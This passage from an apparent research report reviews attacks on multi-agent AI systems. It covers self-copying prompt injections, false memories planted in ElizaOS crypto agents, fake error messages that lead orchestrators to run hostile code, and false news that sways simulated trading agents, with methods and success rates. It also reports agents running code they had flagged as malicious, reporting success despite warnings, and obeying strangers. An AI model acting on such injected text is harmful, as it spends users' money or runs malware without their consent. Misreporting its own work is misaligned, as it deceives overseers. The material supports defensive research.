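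*The Relay* also cites a figure that 88% of organizations have had confirmed or suspected agent security incidents. This appears to come from a survey of 919 people by the software company Gravitee. AI CERTs reports the same figure and warns that it includes suspected cases, so it may overstate the problem. The figure covers all kinds of incidents involving agents, so it doesn't show how often one agent has tricked another into trading. A real theft took place in May 2026, from a wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok, but neither *The Relay* nor Cisco's sentence is evidence of an earlier theft.

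### A single report

Unit 42's attacker had a conversation with the financial agent, but an attacker who controls only a web page usually has to rely on a single report. That attacker cannot see how either agent reacts and cannot correct a failed attempt.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how planted text passes from one agent to the next when each rewrites the previous agent's work. They simulated chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long out of date. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the planted text. Other agents, with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer, then refined the result in turn.

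The simpler attack told the first agent to say "perform A", so that the second agent would receive it as an instruction. The other attack copied itself from agent to agent, like a computer virus. Its text told each agent to drop its original task and to copy the whole text into its output for the next agent. The text also assigned jobs to agents according to their tools and included a space for stolen data. When the attack was meant to fool the user, the last agent left the text out so that the user would not see it.

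In one version of the experiment, every agent could read the full message history. For scams, malicious links and manipulated content, self-copying text had a 13.92% higher success rate on GPT-4o than the simpler attack, and was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when the aim was to steal data and the chain had more than three agents, the simpler attack did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying the text added to the agents' already complicated task.

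In another version, each agent saw only part of the history. This lowered the success rate of self-copying text by about 20%, because the chain broke if any one agent failed to pass the text on. The simpler attack had trouble getting past the second agent.

In Ann's case, an attacker only needs to reach the second agent, which holds the brokerage token. They could leave out the self-copying text and tell the research agent what to put in its report. Self-copying text would be more useful against a firm that passes research through an analyst, a risk reviewer and a writer before it reaches the agent that trades.

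Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but when it obeyed, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the harmful task better. A more capable research agent may therefore be fooled by fewer pages but carry out the attacker's instructions better when it is fooled.

Sometimes an attacker only needs the first agent to output a short piece of text. Pillar Security examined Google's online code repository for ADK, where an AI agent could post comments and other software watched those comments for a mention of a second agent with more privileges. Pillar's researcher set out to make the first agent begin its reply with that mention, so that the software would start the second agent with the attacker's prompt. In a design like this, a program passes the message on when it finds a fixed phrase, without checking whether the request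 is sensible.

### A conversation

A conversation lets the attacker ask for a little at a time, see what the financial agent reveals, and choose the next message accordingly. The questions in Unit 42's first test worked this way. A research agent might reasonably ask what the user already owns before picking out relevant news, so the financial agent would have to consider the questions together to see that they added up to a description of its own tools.

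Some evidence suggests that persistence helps attackers. Help Net Security reports that in tests on eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), the highest success rate for attacks spread over several turns was 92%. The attacks sought forbidden content and unsafe actions, not stock purchases. The result still suggests that a model that refuses a bad request once may accept it after the attacker has built up to it over several messages.

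Unit 42 argues that A2A differs from MCP because an agent reached over A2A can remember the exchange and use a model to adapt, while an MCP server usually handles each call separately and runs fixed code. This is true of typical MCP servers, but a hostile operator could put a model behind one too.

Despite these advantages, this method leaves more evidence than a poisoned report, which is one entry in a log and may look quite normal. The first of Unit 42's attacks left 17 rows of exchanges about the financial assistant's settings in the middle of a request for news, which anyone who read the log would have found odd.

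### A shared memory

An attacker can also plant text that does nothing until the agent retrieves it from memory. If several agents or users share that memory, a false entry from one of them can affect what an agent does for another.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The paper cites an estimate that bots built with ElizaOS together manage more than $25 million. The framework keeps private keys and tokens away from the model, so an attacker can't get the model to reveal them, but the model still decides when to use them.

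The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, describe an agent's context at time t as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

where p is what users type, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history of interactions. An ordinary indirect injection adds the attacker's text to d. A memory injection adds text δ to the history, so that the agent works from

c* = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ ⊕ δ)

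where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted the text. The attacker succeeds if this makes the agent likely to take an action that the user would not have allowed. In Ann's case, h would contain her earlier orders and preferences, which her financial agent has good reason to trust.

The researchers started with an ordinary prompt injection. They gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, and somebody replied to it on X asking it to send 0.001 ETH, a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether, to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on a test network, where the coins have no value, and then on Ethereum's main network with real money. The researchers then put replies from X between tags and told the model to treat anything inside the tags as untrusted data, which stopped the attack.

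The tags were not enough when the agent's context included a similar payment. If the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, ElizaOS added it to the context, and the malicious request on X looked consistent with it. None of the defences that relied on instructions in the prompt then blocked the request.

The researchers then planted a false memory. On the chat service Discord, an attacker sent the agent a long message that contained invented conversation history, in the format ElizaOS uses for its own, and ended with an ordinary question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a different user later asked the same agent on X to transfer some ETH, it sent the ETH to the attacker's address. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes such an assistant as having misremembered something said on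 Discord, rather than having been hacked.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction into an agent's database, and the agent redirected a transfer to the attacker. An attacker would need access to the database, which is harder to get than a Discord account. Both memory attacks took place on test networks, and only the ordinary injection transferred real money.

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attacks, to measure how often such attacks work. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Stronger models resisted ordinary injections better, and the success rate of these injections against Claude Sonnet 3.7 was close to zero. Planted memories still worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced reasoning model in the study.

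The researchers gave the ordinary injections an advantage by using persuasive wording that mentioned the user's name and the agent's model, while they introduced the planted memories with a neutral sentence. One system prompt told the agents to ask the user before any financial transaction, but when the false memory was subtle, they often made the transaction without asking. In one of the benchmark's planted memories, an action is "pre-approved" and needs no confirmation, so an agent that believes the memory has no reason to ask.

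The benchmark measured the 55.1% success rate by placing the false memories directly in front of the model. A real attacker would first have to get a false memory stored, and the agent would then have to retrieve it at the right moment, so the figure is not the success rate of a complete attack. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to act on false memories. After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of such attacks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only simple, single-step tasks and the kind of attack used in training were tested.

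Shaw Walters, the creator of ElizaOS, replied that the framework essentially replaces lots of buttons on a web page. In his view, just as a web developer shouldn't give visitors a button that runs malicious code, people who deploy ElizaOS agents should limit them to a short list of approved actions.

This is sensible advice for an agent that answers strangers on Discord and has no need to move money. It would not have helped the user on X, who wanted the agent to transfer ETH. Transfers would have been on the approved list, and the false memory changed only the recipient. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer if the user had kept it somewhere the agent could not rewrite it.

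## Why agents act on messages from other agents

Once a poisoned report reaches Ann's financial agent, whether the attack works depends on how the agent treats the report. Most of the experiments below test whether agents obey instructions, not whether they believe false findings. The requests they use are usually far more obviously harmful than an order for shares.

### Training to be helpful

Developers train language models to complete the tasks they receive and to refuse certain harmful ones. Models comply with other requests unless they have a reason to refuse. If Ann's research agent writes "please also buy 10 shares of X", the request doesn't resemble the ones models are trained to refuse, so a financial agent would carry it out by default.

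*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents took orders only from their owners. The agents complied with most requests from other people, including some the owner had never mentioned. One agent handed over a file of 124 email records, with sender addresses and subject lines. The agents refused only openly suspicious requests, such as one to transfer their configuration files. They showed some awareness of whom they worked for, but this rarely stopped them from complying when a request seemed harmless. Because the requests came from people, the result suggests that agents tend to help whoever asks, not that they place special trust in other agents.

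An agent's place in a hierarchy may also matter. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent gave another unsafe prompts, and the receiving agent complied more often when it had the lower status. This is mildly reassuring for Ann, because her financial agent commissions the research and is in that sense the senior one. A firm whose "chief strategist" agent sends tasks to a trading agent has a less favourable arrangement, because the trading agent is the junior one.

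### No reliable mark of the author

Role tags separate Ann's request, the research report and the financial agent's own earlier reasoning in the model's context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state, to recognise the role. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from the tags.

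When a text's style conflicted with its tag, the style had more influence on which role the model assigned to the text. The model internally represented text written to sound like a user as coming from a user, and gave it some of a user's authority. So an attacker who can imitate the style of a trusted role may not need to forge its tag.

This could be a particular problem between agents because a language model writes the research report, perhaps the same model that runs the financial agent, and its measured analysis will sound much like the financial agent's own reasoning. If style influences the financial agent more than tags do, it might treat the research agent's conclusion partly as its own. This inference from the finding about style still needs testing on real reports.

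An agent is also more likely to follow an instruction in some places than in others. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a software project's documentation file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction placed elsewhere. Documentation normally explains how to do things, so an instruction there looks normal. The paper also links some of the variation between places to recency, because text that arrives just before the agent acts tends to have more influence. A research report that the financial agent has just requested has both advantages.

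In the same experiments, a failed attack counted as resistance only if the agent had read the planted text. Agents that read an instruction but did not carry it out mostly did not flag it. Ann would therefore often not learn of a failed attack, and the attacker could try again with a different page.

### Instructions about colleagues

Developers sometimes write this trust into the system prompt. The prompt for a team of agents has to explain who does what, so it is natural to include a line such as "rely on the research agent for market information."

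The text surrounding a rule can greatly affect whether an agent follows it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave agents a regulation to follow and varied the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included a blanket authorization from a manager, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. Merely mentioning that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 41 percentage points in Nemotron and 28 in Grok, but did not significantly change it in any other model.

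Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied trust directly in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In each of their 19 scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony, a custodian agent holds sensitive information and a seeker agent asks it for help. For example, a project manager preparing a budget needs a team's total cost, and the custodian should give the total without names or salaries.

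The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high). In the scenarios, the setting takes the form of a sentence, such as "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much". They then measured

over-exposure rate = conversations that disclose more than the task needs ÷ all conversations at that setting

Over 1,488 conversations, the rate rose with trust. These are the averages for the four models in AgentScope, the main framework the researchers used to run the agents:

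| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

For GPT and DeepSeek, most of the increase came between low trust and the default, and explicitly praising the colleague added only 7 or 8 points. If this pattern holds in Ann's case, saying nothing about the colleague's reliability is nearly as risky as vouching for it, and adding a warning would help more than removing praise.

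The framework made about as much difference as the trust setting. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much 12% of the time in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. Xu and colleagues measure sensitivity to trust by the variance of this rate across the three trust settings, which they call authorization drift. It was about three times as high for Llama-3-8B (0.078) as for GPT (0.024).

These results show that models respond to what a prompt says about a colleague, which is partly instruction-following. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and an employee asks the manager for the password to help move the gold. In AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek always gave it to the trusted employee and never to the distrusted one, though DeepSeek was less consistent in the other two frameworks. Many human managers would also tell only an employee they trusted, but the measure counts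 telling the trusted employee as over-exposure. The paper also describes rules that make the custodian less strict and more talkative as the trust setting rises. If the researchers built those rules into the test, the rules caused some of the increase in over-exposure.

The 1,488 conversations are split across every combination of scenario, trust setting, model and framework, which leaves about four for each. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single scenario. The custodian had no tools, so the study measured what agents disclose, not what actions they take.

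### A good record

An agent may also come to trust another agent by working with it. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), models played repeated games with a partner, remembered earlier games, and chose how often to check the partner's work. When the partner was always reliable, Claude Opus's checks per game fell from 4.9 to 1.3, Claude Sonnet's from 5.3 to 2.2, GPT-5.1's from 2.8 to 0.4, and Gemini Pro's from 2.6 to 0.6. The smaller models changed much less, and Gemini Flash hardly at all.

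Checking a proven partner less is sensible because checks take time. But this lets a hostile operator gain trust through a run of honest reports, and stronger models give that trust more readily. After one failure in the first game, agents checked more, although the checking eased over later games. An operator who was reliable from the start would avoid this extra checking.

An attacker can exploit the financial agent's trust in the research agent just by poisoning a web page that the research agent reads. Ann's research agent may have sent a hundred accurate reports, and the financial agent will read the next one with that record in mind. The record shows that the research agent has been honest and competent, but not that the sources it used today are reliable.

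### Requests that lose their source

When the research agent restates something it read on a web page, the financial agent sees a message from an agent it works with, not the page itself. It may have no way to tell the research agent's own conclusions from claims written by a stranger.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed that an attacker who controls only a web page or a file can get a team of agents to run a hostile program. They built their teams with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and the agents could browse, read files and run code. In most of these teams, an orchestrator assigned work to the other agents and used their status reports to decide what to do next. The attacker's page or file contained text that looked like a routine error message, according to which the content would open only if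 somebody ran a program. The agent that read the text passed the error on, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the program.

In the main web version of the attack, the hostile code ran in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it organised the agents. Rates for individual combinations of agent setup and model ranged from 2%, for MetaGPT on Gemini 1.5 Flash, to 100%, for one AutoGen team on GPT-4o-mini.

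The researchers also had the user ask directly for malicious code. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the code. But the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials when the teams used GPT-4o. Triedman and colleagues describe the reading agents as confused deputies that hide the origin of the attacker's request, so the orchestrator receives it as output from a trusted agent. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini 1.5 models, which never refused the direct request and ran the code about 40% of the time.

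However, the request itself changed on the way. A user who asks for malicious code reveals the purpose, whereas the fake error presents the program as a step towards opening a file. GPT-4o may have complied because the step looked like routine work, whoever reported it. The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. In the main version, the page sent the agents to fetch a second file, and this worked 58% to 64% of the time in AutoGen. When the attacker put everything on one page, the attack worked only 19% to 22% of the time, although the agents and their working relationships were the same.

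Triedman and colleagues consider the attack distinct from indirect prompt injection, because three older injection texts almost never worked on the same teams. By the usual definition it is still an indirect injection, since the agents follow an instruction that arrived in a document. The attack seems to have worked better than the older texts because it fitted the team's routine, in which the orchestrator has to respond to errors or the task would stop at the first broken link. The "processing requirements" in Unit 42's second test exploited a similar routine, since a financial assistant that needs a news briefing has a reason to do whatever the research assistant claims to need first.

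Warnings also got lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. Something similar could happen to Ann if her research agent noticed that only one obscure site had reported X's contract but left that out of the summary.

### The same command by three routes

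In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared how agents respond to malicious commands from different sources. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware through the user's message, hidden text in a retrieved document, or a request from another agent.

The paper's two versions report very different main results. In the first, 41.2% of the 17 models tested were vulnerable to the direct command, 52.9% to the poisoned document and 82.4% to the peer agent. In the second, which covered 18 models, the corresponding figures were 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%.

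The main reason is that the second version gave the attacker more chances. The first used a single malicious prompt. The second used six, made from two messages and three forms of the command, with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. If a model had a 30% chance of falling for each prompt, independently of the others, it would fall for at least one of six 88% of the time. One of the six is the prompt from the first version, and the detailed results show that on this prompt the two versions nearly agree:

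| Route | First version, one prompt | Second version, same prompt | Second version, all six prompts | Second version, models that fell for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 41.2% | 50% | 74% | 94.4% |
| Poisoned document | 52.9% | 50% | 58% | 83.3% |
| Peer agent | 82.4% | 83% | 81% | 100% |

The 100% figure means that a peer request worked at least once on every model. Across the 108 model-prompt pairs, peer requests succeeded on 88 and direct requests on 80, a much smaller gap than the first version suggested.

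The gap also depends on wording. The first message, which replaced some letters with numbers, urged the agent to run the command immediately. It succeeded about 61% of the time by the direct route and 91% through a peer. The second message told the agent to disregard what it knew about a topic and run the command before answering. It succeeded more often by the direct route, about 87% of the time compared with 72% through a peer. Of the 18 models, six complied with more prompts from a peer than from a user, five with fewer, and seven with the same number.

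Some of the most resistant models changed the most. Llama 4 ran none of the six when they came from a user and four when they came through a peer. Claude 4 Opus went from two to five, and Claude 4 Sonnet from one to four. These results are the paper's best evidence for its claim that models apply weaker safeguards to other agents, because these models resisted most of the six when they came from a user.

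Even so, the experiment changed more than the sender. In the direct test, the command came inside one of the two pushy messages, while the second agent in the peer test received the bare command. Some models may have reacted to the pushiness. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), openly adversarial wording lowered compliance in Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 but raised it in Claude Sonnet. In the first version, the direct test also included an instruction to look for anything malicious before running the command, which the peer test apparently lacked. The system prompt for the peer test also stated that other agents invoke the agent "to complete specific operations", which makes obeying them its job. To isolate peer trust, Lupinacci and colleagues would have needed a user to send the same bare command to an agent with the same prompt.

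Some models ran the command even after identifying it as malicious, which is hard to explain as misplaced trust. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that agents tend to treat having a tool as permission to use it, which would apply to a brokerage tool as much as to a command line.

### Changing only the sender

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a controlled design, which the malware tests lacked. An agent makes an audit judgment and then receives a message that disagrees with it but offers no argument. The researchers left out arguments because a well-argued objection would give the agent new information, and changing its answer might then be reasonable. In the basic version, only the description of the sender changes: an engagement partner, the chief financial officer, a peer or an outside reviewer. The control is a neutral message that thanks the agent and asks it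 to confirm or revise its answer, because a second request can shift an answer by itself.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) has the closest comparison for actions. It tested 16 models on tasks where a request cited some authority, and the agents acted on the request at similar rates whoever had supposedly sent it. But the scenarios differed between senders, and the wording may have too, so an opposite effect of the scenario could have hidden an effect of the sender. The status experiment did find a difference, but it scored unsafe answers in conversation, not actions.

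If the sender has little effect on whether an agent acts on a message, it is slightly misleading to say that "agents trust other agents." Agents would act on plausible requests from anyone, and other agents would stand out only because they send so many of them. Telling Ann's financial agent who wrote a message would then change little unless something also made the agent use that information.

### Requests that look harmless

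The malware experiments test whether one agent can get another to do something it would otherwise refuse. The attacker in Ann's case does not have to overcome a refusal, because buying 10 shares is legal, common and what the tool is for. The financial agent would do it at once if Ann asked. The purchase is wrong only because she did not ask for it, so training a model to recognise harmful requests gives her little protection.

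Xu and colleagues saw a related pattern, in which agents were better at detecting an attacker than at recognizing when a colleague's reasonable-sounding request fell outside the agreed task. The over-exposure rate was 20% when somebody impersonated a trusted party and gave openly malicious instructions, and 41% for emergencies and other requests outside the task.

Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three models a more limited tool, which could only check whether a machine was reachable. When the malicious command came from a user or a document, the models added it to the machine's address and passed both to the tool. When it came from another agent, all three extracted the address and dropped the rest. When the tool could also run other programs, the attack through another agent succeeded on all three.

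An order tool like the one at Ann's broker is narrow in the first sense. An agent that receives a rambling message with a purchase in it would probably extract the ticker and the quantity and drop the rest. But a narrow tool prevents misuse only when the harm lies outside its normal function, and here the attacker needs only an ordinary order for that ticker and quantity.

The financial agent would have to compare the purchase with what Ann asked for, and Unit 42's second test shows that this safeguard can fail. If Ann has given her agent a standing instruction to trade on news, the comparison doesn't help, because a purchase based on a false finding still matches what she asked for.

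### What newer models change

Most of the success rates above come from models that are now out of date. Triedman's teams ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Lupinacci's strongest models were from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generations, and Xu's most dramatic result came from Llama-3-8B, which was small even for its time. Developers have since released several generations of models with more training against injection. Patlan and colleagues had already found ordinary injections nearly useless against Claude Sonnet 3.7, so 45% and 82% are not reliable estimates of p₃ for an agent on a current model.

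The reasons agents act on each other's messages have held up better than the numbers. The documentation result comes from GPT-5.4, a much newer model than any in the 2025 experiments. The result is a ratio, so it does not show how often GPT-5.4 obeys planted instructions, but it does show that the model still trusts text more in some places than in others. Checking declined most in the more capable models, so greater capability may strengthen this cause.

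Ann could still infer from a low score on an injection benchmark that a crude command hidden in a web page is unlikely to get past either agent. The score would be weaker evidence about a polite request for 10 shares, and weakest about an invented contract, because an agent can believe the contract is real without following any instruction.

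## Trades made on false research

A filter that looks for commands will miss a false finding, such as an invented contract for X, because the finding contains no command. If Ann has told her financial agent to buy on contract news, both agents can do exactly what she asked, and the financial agent can still buy X as the attacker intended.

The effect of a false claim on a trade depends on how much weight the agents give it relative to everything else they have read. Three recent studies measured this in simulated trading. Markets were reacting to false news long before anyone traded with language models.

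### The Associated Press tweet

Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*, the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, in two minutes. AP quickly disowned the tweet, and the index had recovered by 1:18 p.m. Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) reported that the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. US prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, which publicly supported Syria's government. The Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists the false tweet among the group's attacks.

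The traders sold without being told to, because selling would have been sensible if the story had been true. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) attributes their trust to AP's reputation and to the check mark on its verified account. Twitter users also repeated the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, so a trader could have seen it from many accounts that all relied on one source.

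Programs may have sold as well as people. In *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets to Drop*, Zarroli reported that Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading blamed high-speed trading programs for the speed of the fall and pointed out that computers could now read news. Less than a year earlier, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, had predicted that hackers would post a fake story, Twitter bots would repeat it, and the market would crash as a result. In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) considered this prediction close to what happened.

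*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) warned that automatic trading systems could not check facts, and described a case closer to Ann's. Trading algorithms picked up an orchestrated online conversation about one company and began trading heavily in its shares. Investors had lost money by the time analysts recognised the operation and trading stopped. AP could correct the false tweet within minutes because it knew it had not written it. A false report of a contract at a small company might go uncorrected for days.

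### One false article in ten

A team of language models reads more than one headline, so a false story is only part of the team's evidence. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often planted material changes such a team's final decision.

The team of AI agents had four roles. Analysts read prices, company accounts, news and social media, and wrote reports. Two researchers debated the reports, one arguing for the asset and one against. A trader then proposed whether to buy, sell or hold the asset that day, and a risk manager made the final decision. The main test used GPT-4.1 and covered Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin on 61 trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 decisions. The models' training data ended before that quarter, so they could not have remembered its prices.

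The researchers ran each day with and without an attack and calculated

attack success rate = #{i : cᵢ ≠ tᵢ and aᵢ = tᵢ} ÷ #{i : cᵢ ≠ tᵢ}

where cᵢ is the clean decision in case i, aᵢ is the decision under attack, tᵢ is the decision the attacker wants, and # counts the cases. The formula leaves out cases in which the team would have done what the attacker wanted anyway. For example, the clean team bought on 122 of the 305 occasions. An attacker who wanted a purchase therefore had 183 decisions to change, and false news changed 35 of them, or 19.1%.

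| Attack | What the attacker controls | Success towards selling | Success towards buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 10% of the news analyst's articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 10% of the social media analyst's posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One-sided argument | A researcher's prompt | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed objective | The trader's prompt | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Fake order to suspend risk controls | The risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

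False news is the closest match to Ann's case. The researchers replaced articles with invented ones, such as a report of record earnings, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

The compromised researcher sends the agents after it a slanted argument, not a command. It was prompted to argue for one side whatever the data showed, appeal to authority and the fear of missing out, and dismiss bad figures as temporary. This attack worked about twice as often as false news. An outsider would have to tamper with the researcher's prompt, but anyone who runs a hostile research agent already controls its prompt.

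The very high rates for the risk manager come from an instruction, so they are better evidence of obedience than of the effect of false research. They also show what happens when no agent comes after the compromised one. Na and colleagues attribute the result to the fake order combined with control of the final decision, not to the role itself. Ann's financial agent also makes the final decision, so anything that persuades it to trade leads to an order.

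Adding more false news brought the attacker diminishing returns. When the researchers raised the false share of articles from 10% to 40%, the attack's success rate at pushing the agents to buy rose from 19.1% to 28.4%, but at 80% it reached only 30.6%. The attack still failed on more than two thirds of the days, presumably because the agents' prices, company accounts and social media posts had not been tampered with.

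The results also varied widely between assets. False news persuaded the team to sell Tesla on 56.2% of the days when it otherwise wouldn't have, but to buy it on only 4.9%. Without false news, the team never bought Tesla. It usually bought Microsoft, and there the rates were 54.5% towards buying and 10.3% towards selling. Na and colleagues suggest that most of their attacks are harder in the direction the system already favours, because the days when it decides otherwise are the ones when its decision is firmest. That fits the small gap in the pooled figures, but for four of the five assets false news worked better in the favoured direction. Some of these rates rest on few days (16 for selling Tesla), so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, an agent with a standing instruction to buy on contract news is an easy target for false news of a contract, since it is already inclined to buy.

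Far fewer people write about X than about Apple, so fewer articles would contradict a planted story. Na and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies with little coverage. However, they put the false articles directly into the news feed, while a real attacker would first have to get them there.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* reports attacks on the same four roles for six technology stocks and also finds weaknesses in all four roles. It appears to be an earlier version of the same work, so it is not independent confirmation.

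### Majority vote or final agent

Whether one bad report changes the decision depends partly on how the system combines it with the others. Suppose Ann has three analysts that each rate X from 0 to 10, and an attacker controls one of them and makes it always give a 10. The system could use a majority vote, where a rating of 6 or more counts as a vote to buy and two votes are enough. Or a final agent could read all three ratings and buy if their average is 6 or more.

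| | Honest analysts | Compromised analyst | Majority vote | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 and 4 | 10 | One vote, no purchase | Average 6.0, buys |
| Tuesday | 7 and 0 | 10 | Two votes, buys | Average 5.7, no purchase |
| Wednesday | 3 and 2 | 10 | One vote, no purchase | Average 5.0, no purchase |

If the third analyst had been honest and rated X at 3, neither the vote nor the average would have led to a purchase on any of these days. On Monday, the average failed because one extreme rating pulled up two lukewarm ones. The vote protected Ann that day because it ignores how enthusiastic each analyst is. On Tuesday, the vote failed because the two honest analysts disagreed, so the third analyst's vote decided the result.

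The compromised analyst can decide the vote only when the two honest analysts disagree. If each of them independently recommends X on 20 days in 100, they will disagree on about 32 days in 100. Ann could require all three analysts to agree, which would leave the attacker only about four days in 100, but her agents would then rarely buy anything.

A real final agent reads text rather than calculating a plain average. On Wednesday, the compromised report might contain the claim that X has just won a contract, while the honest ones cover its debts and share price and include nothing that contradicts the claim. The final agent could reasonably decide that the news matters most and give that report 60% of the weight and the others 20% each. The combined rating would then be 7, and the agent would buy.

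### Four layouts

Na and colleagues compared four ways of connecting three analysts, who covered the market, social media and the news. In the centralized layout, a single agent reads all three reports and decides. In the linear layout, the analysts' work passes from one agent to the next. The hybrid layout lets each analyst revise its report after reading the others, and then averages the results. The decentralized layout has no final agent and takes a majority vote.

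To summarize how well a false signal should survive in each, they devised the Adversarial Signal Preservation Score:

APS = (1 − p) ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra stages at which agents combine or revise reports before the decision, and p is 1 if the agents vote and 0 if they don't. The score is based on the assumptions that each extra stage weakens the signal and that a vote removes it. The score is 1 for the centralized layout, 0.5 for the linear one, 0.33 for the hybrid and 0 for the vote.

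These are the success rates for false news on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model:

| | Vote (APS 0) | Hybrid (0.33) | Linear (0.5) | Centralized (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, towards selling | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, towards buying | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3, towards selling | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, towards buying | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

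Only the first row follows the score. When the attacker wanted GPT-4.1 to buy, the vote was the worst of the four layouts, for the same reason it failed on Tuesday. At least one honest analyst already wanted to buy on 44.6% of the days open to attack, so the compromised analyst could complete a majority. The attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 44.2%. Honest votes to sell must have been much rarer, because the vote stopped nearly every attack that pushed for a sale.

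Corrupting a second analyst's sources raised the success rate of attacks meant to make the agent buy to 68.7%. Some attacks still failed because an analyst who reads false material does not always reach the conclusion the attacker wants.

Qwen3's hybrid result contradicts the other assumption, that revision would dilute the false report. The attack towards selling worked more often in the hybrid layout than in the centralized one, 29.0% against 16.7%. The honest analysts may have read the false report and repeated its claims in their own, in which case the final average counted the same claims several times.

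Na and colleagues introduced the score after seeing their results and describe it as a rough guide. Averaged over all attacks, it correlates strongly with success (0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3), but each correlation is based on four data points. Over the 240 individual runs, the rank correlation is only 0.18. Ann would learn more by checking how often her own analysts disagree.

### What a changed decision costs

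An attacker can change a decision without costing the victim anything. To measure the damage, Na and colleagues gave a simulated portfolio $100,000, replaced one day's clean decision with the attacked one, and compared the final balances. The median loss from a successful attempt was zero for four of the five attacks, including false news and the attack on the risk manager, which nearly always succeeded. False news attempts left the portfolio $4 better off on average. The compromised researcher caused the largest average loss, $60 per attempt.

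One reason is that the portfolio was always either fully invested or entirely in cash. If it already held Apple, another decision to buy changed nothing. When a decision did change the position, the price was about as likely to move in the victim's favour as against it, because the attacker in the simulation had no influence on the market.

A sustained attack did more damage. Without one, the voting layout beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.27 percentage points over the quarter. Three months of false news that favoured buying cut this lead to 0.27 points, and cut the centralized layout's lead from 5.37 points to 1.37.

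The voting layout's large loss was probably due as much to the market as to the layout. Its clean version decided to buy only 11 times in 305, so it must have spent much of the quarter in cash, and it could gain 12 points that way only if prices fell. The attack made it buy, which brought its result close to that of buying and holding. In a rising market, trading on the same false news could have made money.

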